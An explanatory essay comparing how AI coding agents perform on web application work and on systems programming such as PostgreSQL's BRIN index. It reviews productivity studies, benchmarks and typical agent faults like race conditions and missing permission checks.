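# Where AI coding models help and fail: web applications compared with systems programming

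## Web application work, systems programming and how coding agents handle them

AI coding models are language models, trained on very large amounts of text, that write and change computer code. Programmers use them for nearly every kind of software, but many have thought that they help a lot with routine web work and little or not at all with low-level work such as compilers and databases. In 2026 coding agents built and ported large systems programs, so this view needs to be checked against current results.

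Web application work means building and changing browser interfaces, server endpoints (the addresses at which a server answers requests), database queries and connections to outside services such as payment providers. Developers usually use a standard framework, which is ready-made code that determines how the parts fit together. Systems programming means writing the software that other software runs on, where the programmer must directly control memory, timing, hardware behaviour or how computations running at the same time share data (concurrency).

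A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. It must preserve the meaning of every valid program, and most compilers also rearrange the code to make it faster.

A database engine stores data, answers queries about it and keeps it intact when many users write at once or the machine loses power.

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads (parallel strands of execution) run at once on a graphics processor. Its speed depends heavily on how it moves data between the processor's different memories.

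A lock-free data structure, such as a shared queue, lets several threads change the same data without locks, which would make other threads wait. It also guarantees that at least one thread always makes progress. The programmer has to consider every order in which the threads' steps can interleave.

### A web task: a filtered list

Suppose a company invoices customers through a web application, and its accounts staff want a page that lists unpaid invoices fifty at a time, with filters for customer and date. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual path of such a request. Someone writes it up as an issue in a tracker. A developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code, and records the changes in bundles called commits. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the work. After review, someone merges it into the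 main branch, from which the team packages a release.

Most of what the developer must find out at the start is about the business, such as whether a partly paid invoice counts as unpaid or whether a regional manager may see every region. A colleague can answer these questions, which no test can settle, and a wrong guess can usually be fixed with a conversation and some rework.

The database query selects the matching invoices, sorts them and returns rows 1 to 50, or 51 to 100 for the next page. The developer can run it immediately and look at the rows, but a quick look can miss the common mistake of sorting by date alone. If many invoices share a date, the database may order them differently from one request to the next, so an invoice may appear on two pages or on none. Adding the invoice number to the sort order fixes this.

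The server endpoint reads the filter values, checks who sent the request, runs the query and sends the rows to the browser. Frameworks supply a pattern for all of this, and a test can send a request and compare the answer with the expected rows within seconds. A missing permission check is the serious mistake at this step, because the page looks correct to everyone even though one customer can read another's invoices by changing a number in the web address.

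The table, filter boxes and page buttons appear in the browser as soon as the developer reloads the page. After release, the staff notice many of the remaining faults by using the list, and the team can often restore the previous version in minutes. The page only reads data, so a faulty version doesn't change the invoices. It could still leak private data, however, and restoring the previous version wouldn't undo that.

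### A systems task: a new type of database index

A database index lets the engine find rows without reading the whole table. Herrera (2013), in *[RFC] Minmax indexes*, proposed a new type of index for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database engine. PostgreSQL stores a table as a sequence of pages, and the new index would keep only the smallest and largest value in each group of neighbouring pages. A query for sales in March could then skip every group whose latest date falls before March or whose earliest falls after it. In a quick experiment, the index for a table of about 12 GB took up 65 kB. Herrera thought the code too crude to post and asked reviewers to look for flaws in the design first. This happened years before coding agents, so it shows what the task requires but not how well a model would do it.

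This work mostly requires knowledge of the engine. The first function listed in PostgreSQL's *Index Access Method Functions* builds the index from the rows already in the table. An index may also need write-ahead logging, in which the engine records each change in a log so it can restore the data after a crash. According to PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Logging for Extensions*, a developer can use a generic log record, which is simple to implement, or a custom mechanism, which is more flexible.

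Concurrency is harder. PostgreSQL's *Index Locking Considerations* says that an index type that allows simultaneous updates "usually requires extensive and subtle analysis". The engine must write a new row before its index entries, and remove the index entries before the row. A process that reads the index must also keep a "pin" on the index page from which it took its last entry, and VACUUM, the clean-up process, may not delete entries from a pinned page.

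Without the pin, a reader could pick up an index entry that points to slot 7 of a table page. VACUUM could then delete the entry and the row, and a third process could put a different row into slot 7. When the reader fetches slot 7, it may return a row that does not match the query. Ordinary queries would reject the new row as too recent, so the bug would appear only in scans that skip this check, and only when the three processes acted in that order.

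Herrera's index points to groups of pages rather than single rows, and it also had race conditions. While one process scanned a group to compute its summary, another could insert a row with a value larger than any already in the group. The scan could miss the new row, and the insertion did not update the summary either, so later queries would skip a group that held a match. Heikki Linnakangas, a reviewer, described this problem, and Herrera (2014) reported in *BRIN indexes* that version 18 of the patch fixed it and "numerous race conditions and deadlocks". Inserting processes now update a placeholder, which the engine merges with the result of the scan.

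Some faults in the same project were easy to see. When Erik Rijkers tested an early version with page checksums switched on, creating the index immediately failed with an error about an invalid page. Herrera (2013) quoted the error in *Re: Minmax indexes*. Herrera committed the finished work, now called a Block Range Index, on 7 November 2014, nearly seventeen months after the proposal (Herrera, 2014, *BRIN*). The commit added 6,913 lines across 58 files and had three named reviewers and testers each.

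An error still got through. Each BRIN summary has one flag for "all values here are missing" and another for "some values here are missing". Vondra (2022), in *Missing update of all_hasnulls in BRIN opclasses*, reported that if the first value was missing and the second was not, the engine cleared the "all" flag without setting the "some" flag. A search for missing values then skipped the group and returned no rows instead of one, with no error message. The bug dated back to version 9.5, the first with BRIN, and was reported nearly eight years after Herrera's commit.

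The repair was not obvious either. Vondra's first patch set the "some" flag whenever an ordinary value arrived in a group marked "all", and a reviewer thought it looked good apart from a mistake in its tests. But the engine also marks every new, empty group "all", so every group would have ended up with the "some" flag, making the flag meaningless. A second patch left other cases broken, and Vondra then moved the fix to a different function.

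Users got the corrected code in August 2023. PostgreSQL's *Release 12.16* (2023) warned that the update would not correct faulty entries already on disk, and recommended rebuilding any BRIN index that might be used to search for missing values. Restoring an older version of the code, an easy fix for a broken web page, does not repair such an index. PostgreSQL's *Release 15.13* (2025) corrected another BRIN fault that made searches miss rows. The fault dated from version 14 but was rare until version 17 used the same code for parallel index building. In August 2026, PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026) warned users of two index extensions that they might also need to rebuild their indexes.

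### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs a language model in a loop of reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program called the harness builds a prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt as tokens, numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and produces new tokens. These form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as running a shell command. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

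For the invoice list, an agent might search the code for an existing list page, read that page and the invoice table's definition, write the query and the endpoint, and run the tests. If a test fails, the error text goes into the next prompt, and the next edit can address it. The agent follows the same loop for the index type, using output from a C compiler and the database's own tests.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one query, including both input and output. The prompt grows with each tool call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. The agent can then keep working for a long time, though the shortened history can lose details. A large codebase usually will not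 fit in the window, so the agent works from the parts it has found and read. It cannot apply a rule from a file it never opened unless the model already knows the rule from training.

Demirer and colleagues describe three generations of AI coding tools. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next lines as a developer typed. From early 2025, agents could edit several files, run tests and revise their work while the developer watched and approved changes. Agents that work alone for extended periods followed. GitHub's version, introduced in May 2025, takes an assigned issue, starts a virtual machine in the cloud, makes and tests the changes, and puts them into a draft pull request for a person to review. Tools such as Codex and Claude Code now work as either kind of agent. The two kinds differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

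### Oracles and established codebases

How well an agent can correct itself depends on what its tools can detect. An oracle is any procedure that automatically decides whether a program's output is right, such as running a test suite or comparing the output with that of a trusted older program. A compiler is at best a very partial oracle, because it can check that code is valid in its language but can establish little about whether the code does its job.

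In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) measured how much that partial check helps. They gave 16 language models 699 small programming tasks in C, once with a single attempt and once with compiler errors fed back for up to five rounds. With feedback, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. They then checked three tasks by hand. Across the 48 pairs of model and task, outright failures fell from 26 to 14, but correct programs rose only from 12 to 16, a difference they did not consider significant. The hand check is small and the models were far weaker than the best of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but a program from any model can compile and still be incorrect.

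The same search without the index could have served as an oracle for the BRIN fault. It reads the whole table and finds the row that the indexed search misses, so comparing the two answers would have exposed the error. But someone still had to think of the input that triggers the fault, a missing value followed by an ordinary one. Exposing a race between processes also requires the right timing.

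It also matters whether the code is new, because a change to an established codebase must respect years of earlier decisions, some of them in distant files. PostgreSQL has an optimisation that avoids touching indexes when an update leaves the indexed columns alone. Its developers once extended this to columns with only a BRIN index, reasoning that BRIN has no pointers to single rows and that the engine would refresh the summaries anyway. They were right about the pointers but wrong about the summaries, and they withdrew the change in *Revert changes in HOT handling of BRIN indexes* because it could "easily result in corrupted indexes". Web developers face the same problem when they change a ten-year-old invoicing system, while a small compiler begun this morning has few earlier decisions to respect.

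Web work and systems programming also overlap. If the invoice list becomes slow, a developer may keep recent results in memory, and must then work out when a stored result is out of date. Two clerks who edit the same invoice at once can overwrite each other's changes, which is a concurrency fault in a web product. Database developers also write a lot of routine code. Herrera's commit included a 490-line documentation chapter and about 500 lines of catalog entries, the tables where the engine looks up which data types and operators an index supports. The release that fixed BRIN also raised a length limit in a configuration file from 256 to 10,240 bytes and corrected how one extension recognises spaces in its input.

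### Three meanings of "help"

A claim that a model helps with programming can mean that people spend fewer working hours on the same finished task, including checking and correction. For example, the invoice list might take an afternoon instead of two days. More code is weaker evidence of help, because code can pile up before review and release. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who had adopted all three generations of tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

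Coding models can also help people do work they would not otherwise have done. An accountant with no programming training can build the invoice list, or a database developer can try an index design that would never have been worth months of effort. In these cases, there may be no earlier working time to compare with, and the person may even spend more hours programming than before.

A model may also produce a faster program. Program speedup is how many times faster a program runs after a change, and it has no fixed relation to the hours people work. An engineer could spend a week with an agent on a GPU kernel, save no time over working alone, and finish with a kernel that runs twice as fast. If the kernel runs all day on thousands of processors, the speedup may be worth far more than the week of work, but it would be wrong to report it as a doubling of the engineer's productivity.

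## How much time models save, and how this is measured

The time a model saves is the difference between how long a task would have taken without the model and how long it took with it. Researchers can't observe both, because a developer who has built a feature once already knows how to build it. They therefore estimate the time without the model from similar tasks, other developers, the same developer's earlier work, or the developer's own guess.

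Studies also count different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) lists 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and a single study typically used five of them. Hours per task measure time saved directly, while commits and pull requests measure only how much code people submit.

### Randomising tasks

In one kind of trial, developers list the tasks they plan to do, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers log their hours, and because each of them works under both conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out. This gives an estimate of the time saved on tasks the developers chose to list. It counts only the hours until they call a task finished, so it excludes time spent fixing faults that appear later.

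METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The first used AI tools available from February to June 2025 and, according to Dubach, covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

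The second trial began in August 2025, when more developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these data alone can't rule out that AI saved no time.

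*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer relies on this method. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

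Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial records no saving.

The trial had other weaknesses. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how many hours a task had taken. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in the amount of testing or documentation, so the hours were not always spent on equivalent work. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the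 true savings were probably larger than the estimates, and that AI saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Asking developers

Developers in the first trial believed they had gained 20% when they had lost 19%, which is a reason for caution about every figure based on self-reports. A developer easily notices an agent writing 200 lines in a minute, but the time spent waiting for it, reading its code and fixing its mistakes comes in small pieces that are harder to add up. Wittig and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond this trial, with mostly positive effects where researchers asked for opinions and many more neutral or negative ones where researchers measured outcomes objectively or tested them statistically.

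In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of this gain. The estimates also concern the value of the work, which can change by a very different amount than the time it takes.

Three measures of benefit can differ: the gain on tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a small tool in three hours that would have taken 30 by hand, and would have gone without the tool rather than spend 30 hours on it. The agent made the task ten times faster but freed no time, so the benefit is whatever the tool is worth. People who switch to the kinds of tasks that agents do well can therefore accurately report enormous gains even though their old tasks take about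 as long as before.

Self-reports are poor evidence of how many hours a task took, but they are useful for learning what logs don't record, such as whether someone would have attempted the task at all.

### Randomising people

A company can also give a tool to a random group of developers and compare their output with everyone else's. This design prevents developers from holding back suitable tasks and lets them rearrange their whole week around the tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such experiments, run by Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed finished 26% more tasks.

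The combined sample had 4,867 developers, but the standard error was still 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is this imprecise because developers differ so much in how many tasks they complete. The experiments also tested autocomplete, not agents. Repeating them with agents would be difficult, because developers who won't give up AI for half their tasks are even less likely to give it up for all of them.

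### Following developers through their records

Once most developers have access to a tool, researchers can still compare each developer's work before and after that developer started using it. But people often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway.

To deal with this, Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had also opened a pull request on the matching day. They took the second developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two developers in each pair after adoption. The same method gave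 very small effects for two products without AI, which makes it less likely that busy periods or general changes between the years explain the results.

The estimate of 180% more commits is an average of each developer's percentage gain, so it can be much larger than the increase in total commits. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. In the study, too, the effects were larger among less active developers. The data also come from public repositories, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

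*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software firm's private records to track 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the firm, the study compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, given the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI accounted for about 12%, and the rest was associated with accumulated use. The remaining rise in output occurred among all developers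 at once in early 2026. Better models, automatic code review or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so AI's total effect is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter versions gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into more and smaller pull requests. Longer hours explain a little of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers estimated that the extra days explain no more than a fifth of the gain. A count of pull requests per developer doesn't measure hours saved.

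The firm's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the firm had placed no limit on the use of commercial tools and owned many new repositories.

### Why so much code becomes so little extra software

The gains in Demirer and colleagues' data shrink at every step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but made only 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers found a moderate increase in the number of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

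Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part takes up the time. If writing code takes a share *p* of the working week and a model makes it *s* times faster, then all the work together goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A developer who works 39 hours a week might spend a third of that time, 13 hours, writing code and the other 26 hours on meetings, design, review and diagnosing bugs. If a model halves the coding time, the same work takes 32.5 hours, a saving of 17%. If it makes coding ten times faster, the work takes 27.3 hours, a saving of 30%. Even if coding took no time, the other tasks would still take 26 hours, so the developer could finish at most 1.5 times as much work in a week.

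A third is a realistic share for coding. Bain & Company puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the time from first idea to launch. But the calculation assumes that the other 26 hours of the week stay the same, which is rarely true. Agents can shorten some of that work by searching unfamiliar code or tracing a fault, and they can lengthen other parts of it. If the tenfold gain in coding brings four more hours of checking, the week's work takes 31.3 hours and the saving falls from 30% to 20%.

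Demirer and colleagues tried to measure how tightly one stage of the work limits the next. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, written σ, is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra effort to review and integrate it, while above one, plentiful code could largely make up for a shortage of effort. For any value below one, even unlimited code raises the output of the next stage by a factor of at most

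(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises for each 1% more code. If θ is a third, a σ of 0.25 gives a limit of 1.14. This is much stricter than Amdahl's 1.5 because the model holds human effort at the next stage constant, whereas the developer in the example can spend the hours freed from coding on other work.

Code review is one place where work accumulates. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms, including their code, calendars and issue trackers, to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

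The number of finished issues did not rise significantly, and the estimate rules out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become bigger, based on predictions of how long each would take an engineer. Their estimates cover everyone at a firm that adopted a tool, including people who rarely used it, which helps explain why the estimates are lower than those from studies of individual users.

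He and colleagues found that one company got around the bottleneck by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

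The firm did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But counts of undone changes miss many defects, including those nobody has found yet. If the missing review would have caught them, someone will later spend part of the time saved now on fixing them. This matters most for code like the BRIN index, where a fault stayed hidden for years.

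Counts of code from AI companies need the same caution. Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line of new code is worth as much as each line of old code, Kwa used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. That would be a large gain, but far less than eightfold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

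### What the measurements cover by kind of work

The best-known attempt to break down the gains by type of task used repository histories scored by experts. Experienced programmers rate a sample of past code changes for qualities such as difficulty and the time they would take, and the researchers train a program to predict those ratings for many more changes. This lets them compare output across companies without treating every line of code as equal. But the method can't record the hours anyone worked, and mistakes by the experts or the program carry over into its estimates.

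Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford, who later co-wrote the study of the 802 developers, presented estimates of this kind in a 2025 talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* For simple tasks, he estimated productivity gains of 30% to 40% in new projects and 15% to 20% in established codebases. For complex tasks, the estimates were 10% to 15% in new projects and 0% to 10% in established ones. In rarely used languages such as COBOL and Haskell, AI brought little or no gain on simple tasks and lowered productivity on complex ones. These figures describe the tools of early 2025 and are weak evidence of the size of the gain today.

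The categories remain useful because web work and systems programming each span more than one of them. The invoice list is a simple task, and its estimated gain would be about twice as large in a new application as in a ten-year-old one. The BRIN index was a complex change to an established codebase, where the expected gain was close to zero. The expected gain for a small new compiler would be somewhat larger. If systems programmers mostly make complex changes to old code, they could save less time than web developers even if low-level code itself were no harder for a model.

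He and colleagues found a similar difference within one company that sells an online service. After developers started to use AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, which included a core written in Ruby from 2012 onwards, the rise was 12% and not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the researchers could not fully separate its effect from that of the code's age. Still, the gain was much smaller in the older repositories, even though they contained web code rather than a compiler or database engine.

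Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reports larger gains in the categories of work most exposed to AI. It counts security among the less exposed categories because security work depends more on knowledge of the particular company. These categories also do not separate web work from systems work.

Controlled studies of low-level code are scarce. For *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published from 2019 to 2025 that compared programming with and without AI, and found 14 that measured productivity. Six used Python, two used JavaScript, one used C++ and five covered several languages. The C++ study may not concern systems programming, since C++ is also used for games and desktop applications. The studies in several languages may include some low-level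 code. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between languages, but warned that there might be too few studies to reveal one.

The gain depended on the setting. Effects are measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much developers ordinarily differ from one another. The overall gain was 0.33. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, where a typical task asks for a small, self-contained piece of new code with a clear specification. It was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither clearly different from zero. Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to the gain on a change like BRIN or a change to an old invoicing system.

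Systems work is also hard to study in a trial. PostgreSQL's BRIN index took nearly 17 months from proposal to commit, and few people know the database well enough to take part. A researcher could pick smaller changes, but would still have to decide how long to wait before calling them correct. If a developer finishes a change to the locking code in half the time and it corrupts data two years later, researchers who measured only the time to merge would count the change as a success.

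A fixed task with a measurable result, such as making a program faster, avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All participants had the same task, so none could hold back tasks they preferred to do with AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

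The pilot shows more directly than company records can how much a better model adds. He et al. could not detect any extra gain among AI users after the release of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but only 36 developers without AI remained for comparison after the Opus 4.6 release. The pilot's task is also closer to systems programming than most tasks in earlier trials, although speeding up one script is much narrower than changing a database engine.

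But everyone in the pilot had AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working alone. If a person would need 16 hours to get the same result unaided, Opus 4.6 saves 8 hours and Fable 5 saves 11.6. If they would need 8 hours, Opus 4.6 saves nothing and Fable 5 saves 3.6 hours. If a skilled engineer could do it alone in 4 hours, the work takes longer with either model, even though Fable 5 is still 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6.

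## Building and changing web applications

The largest early claims about coding models came from a small web task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot wrote a web server in JavaScript 55.8% faster than those without it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "canonical" figure in research on AI coding. The experiment covered one short program, written from scratch with an autocomplete tool, so it is a poor guide to what agents now do with whole products.

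### Whole applications from a written description

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) measures how well models build complete web applications from the kind of description a non-technical customer might write. The agent starts with an empty workspace and has up to five hours, a terminal, a browser, and test versions of payment and email services. Another agent opens the finished application in a browser and works through 6 to 23 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications.

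On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), the best of 16 models scored 61.8% in early 2026. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard with 93.8%, and 35 entries scored above 80%. Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and cost about $22 per application. The benchmark includes no developers working without AI, so it does not measure time saved.

Tran and colleagues did not assess security, visual design or code quality. Every application was new and used the same set of frameworks. The automatic grader agreed with human reviewers on about 86% of steps, and the reviewers agreed with one another on 89% to 94%, so a lead of a point or two at the top of the leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

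*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test made for Mercor, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers. Eight models each made three attempts to copy 12 business products, including the scheduling service Calendly and the shop platform Shopify. Half the score came from 39 to 187 hidden tests of the server, and half from an agent that used the copy through a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 74%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65%, compared with 83% on Vibe Code Bench, and GLM-5.2 scored 27%, compared with 64%. The results date from August 2026 and don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

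Pass rates varied by feature. Across all models, login features passed 79% of their tests, basic creating and editing of records passed 53%, and rules about time passed 43%. Each product also had one difficult core feature, such as preventing two customers from both buying the last item in a shop. Builds of the Shopify copy passed 72% of the tests in their best category and 8% of the tests for simultaneous checkouts.

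### Scaffold, data model and endpoints

An agent begins by setting up the folders, configuration and libraries that a framework expects. It can run the framework's generator, install packages and work through the resulting errors without help. Vals AI found that most models got some installation commands wrong at first, but the best ones generally succeeded on the second or third try. A person still has to choose the framework and the hosting, because the team may have to keep both for years.

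A designer and an engineer at Evil Martians, a software consultancy, used AI to build the first usable version of a new product in four weeks, including login, payouts to teachers and live video. It was one of the firm's fastest projects. The firm thinks it helped to keep the whole product in one repository built on the Rails framework, which it believes gave the AI "strong architectural constraints". Evil Martians sells such projects, so it has good reason to publicise its successes.

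The data model defines what the database stores and how the records relate. For the invoicing application, an agent can create tables for customers, invoices and payments in minutes. If the description mentions only paid and unpaid invoices, the agent may give each invoice a single yes-or-no field, which can't record a partial payment. Someone who knows the business should check the tables before other code depends on them.

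Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab recorded how such decisions go wrong. They built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, tested as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one case, the database held two identifiers for each support ticket, one for each of two services, and the agent passed the wrong one to the function that updated the ticket. In other cases, agents added redundant columns or did not change the tables when a new request required it.

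Business rules caused trouble even when the user had stated them. One shop was supposed to take 10% off orders over $40, but an agent could apply the discount only to single items over $40. A customer who bought three $20 items would then save nothing instead of $6. A quick test with one $60 item would miss the mistake, because both versions take off $6. A person needs to supply a few worked examples, including orders above and below $40, and the agent can turn them into tests.

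Agents routinely build endpoints that work when the input is valid and requests arrive one at a time. Chauhan and colleagues found that 23 of 24 copies of Notion, a note-taking product, accepted a malformed date or an invalid choice from a list. In 18 of 24 copies of Calendly, customers could book a time that did not exist because the clocks had gone forward.

In 22 of 24 copies of Shopify, two shoppers could buy the same last item. This happens when the server reads the stock, sees one item, confirms the order and then writes zero. If two requests both read the stock before either writes, both orders go through. A safe version lowers the stock in a single database command that works only if some stock remains, and confirms the order only if that command changed a row. A test can send two orders for the last item at once and check that exactly one succeeds.

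The 24 builds include 12 from models that scored below 45% overall. Even if all 12 of those oversold the item, at least 10 of the 12 builds from the four best models did too.

### The interface

Agents have often worked on interfaces without seeing them. At Columbia, a user asked for a calendar in a grid and got the dates in one long vertical line. The code ran and the dates were correct, so neither an error message nor a test of the data would have exposed the problem.

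Many agents can now open the page in a browser, take a screenshot and fix the problems they find. Tran and colleagues found that models using the browser more while building an application also tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). Stronger models may simply test their work more, so this does not establish how much testing helps. When the researchers turned off image input on 20 of the applications, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, while Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking hardly changed.

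In a popular test of front-end work, described in Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users request a website, receive versions from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. On 19 June 2026, after 391,241 votes on 90 models, Arena (2026) had Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1,654 points. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and which costs less than a tenth as much to use, had 1,593. On the usual Elo scale, that 61-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 59% of votes between the two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists many models added in October, so the order may have changed since June.

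A voter can judge a layout at a glance but is unlikely to notice that a button saves the wrong value. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a program for managing customers, passed about 85% of the server tests but only about 14% of the browser checks, because users could not reach many of the features. They found the opposite fault in some of GPT-5.6 Sol's builds, where an action seemed to succeed in the browser but the server recorded it incorrectly or not at all.

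These faults often arise because an application stores the same information in two places. In one of Columbia's examples, a user dragged a task to a new position in a to-do list, and the agent's code updated part of the list's state but not the full order. In the invoice application, a counter might still show 51 unpaid invoices after the list has dropped to 50. Developers can catch many of these errors by reloading the page after every change and comparing what it shows before and after the reload.

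Agents also wrote code that hid failures from users. When an AI summary failed in a journal application, the code logged the error to the browser console and left "Generating…" on the screen. To catch this, someone has to make the service fail on purpose and check what the user sees. People also have to judge whether the staff who will use a page can navigate it.

### Login and permissions

Agents usually handle login with a framework's standard system, but permissions, which control what each user may see and change, depend on business rules and must apply at every endpoint.

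Suppose the invoicing company now wants its customers to log in and see their own invoices. An agent builds a list page and a detail page. Northgate Bakery has invoice 1042, and the browser fetches it from the address `/api/invoices/1042`. The server checks that someone has logged in and then runs this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1042;
```

The agent writes tests to check that the bakery can log in, that its list contains only its own invoices, that invoice 1042 shows the right amount, and that a visitor who has not logged in gets an error. All of them pass, and an accountant who tries the site finds nothing wrong either. But Hill Street Garage, another customer, can log in, put 1042 in the URL and read the bakery's invoice, because the detail endpoint returns any invoice to anyone with an account.

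The query should also require the invoice to belong to the customer who is asking:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1042 AND customer_id = 17;
```

The server must take the number 17 from the login session. If it takes the number from the request, the garage can change that too.

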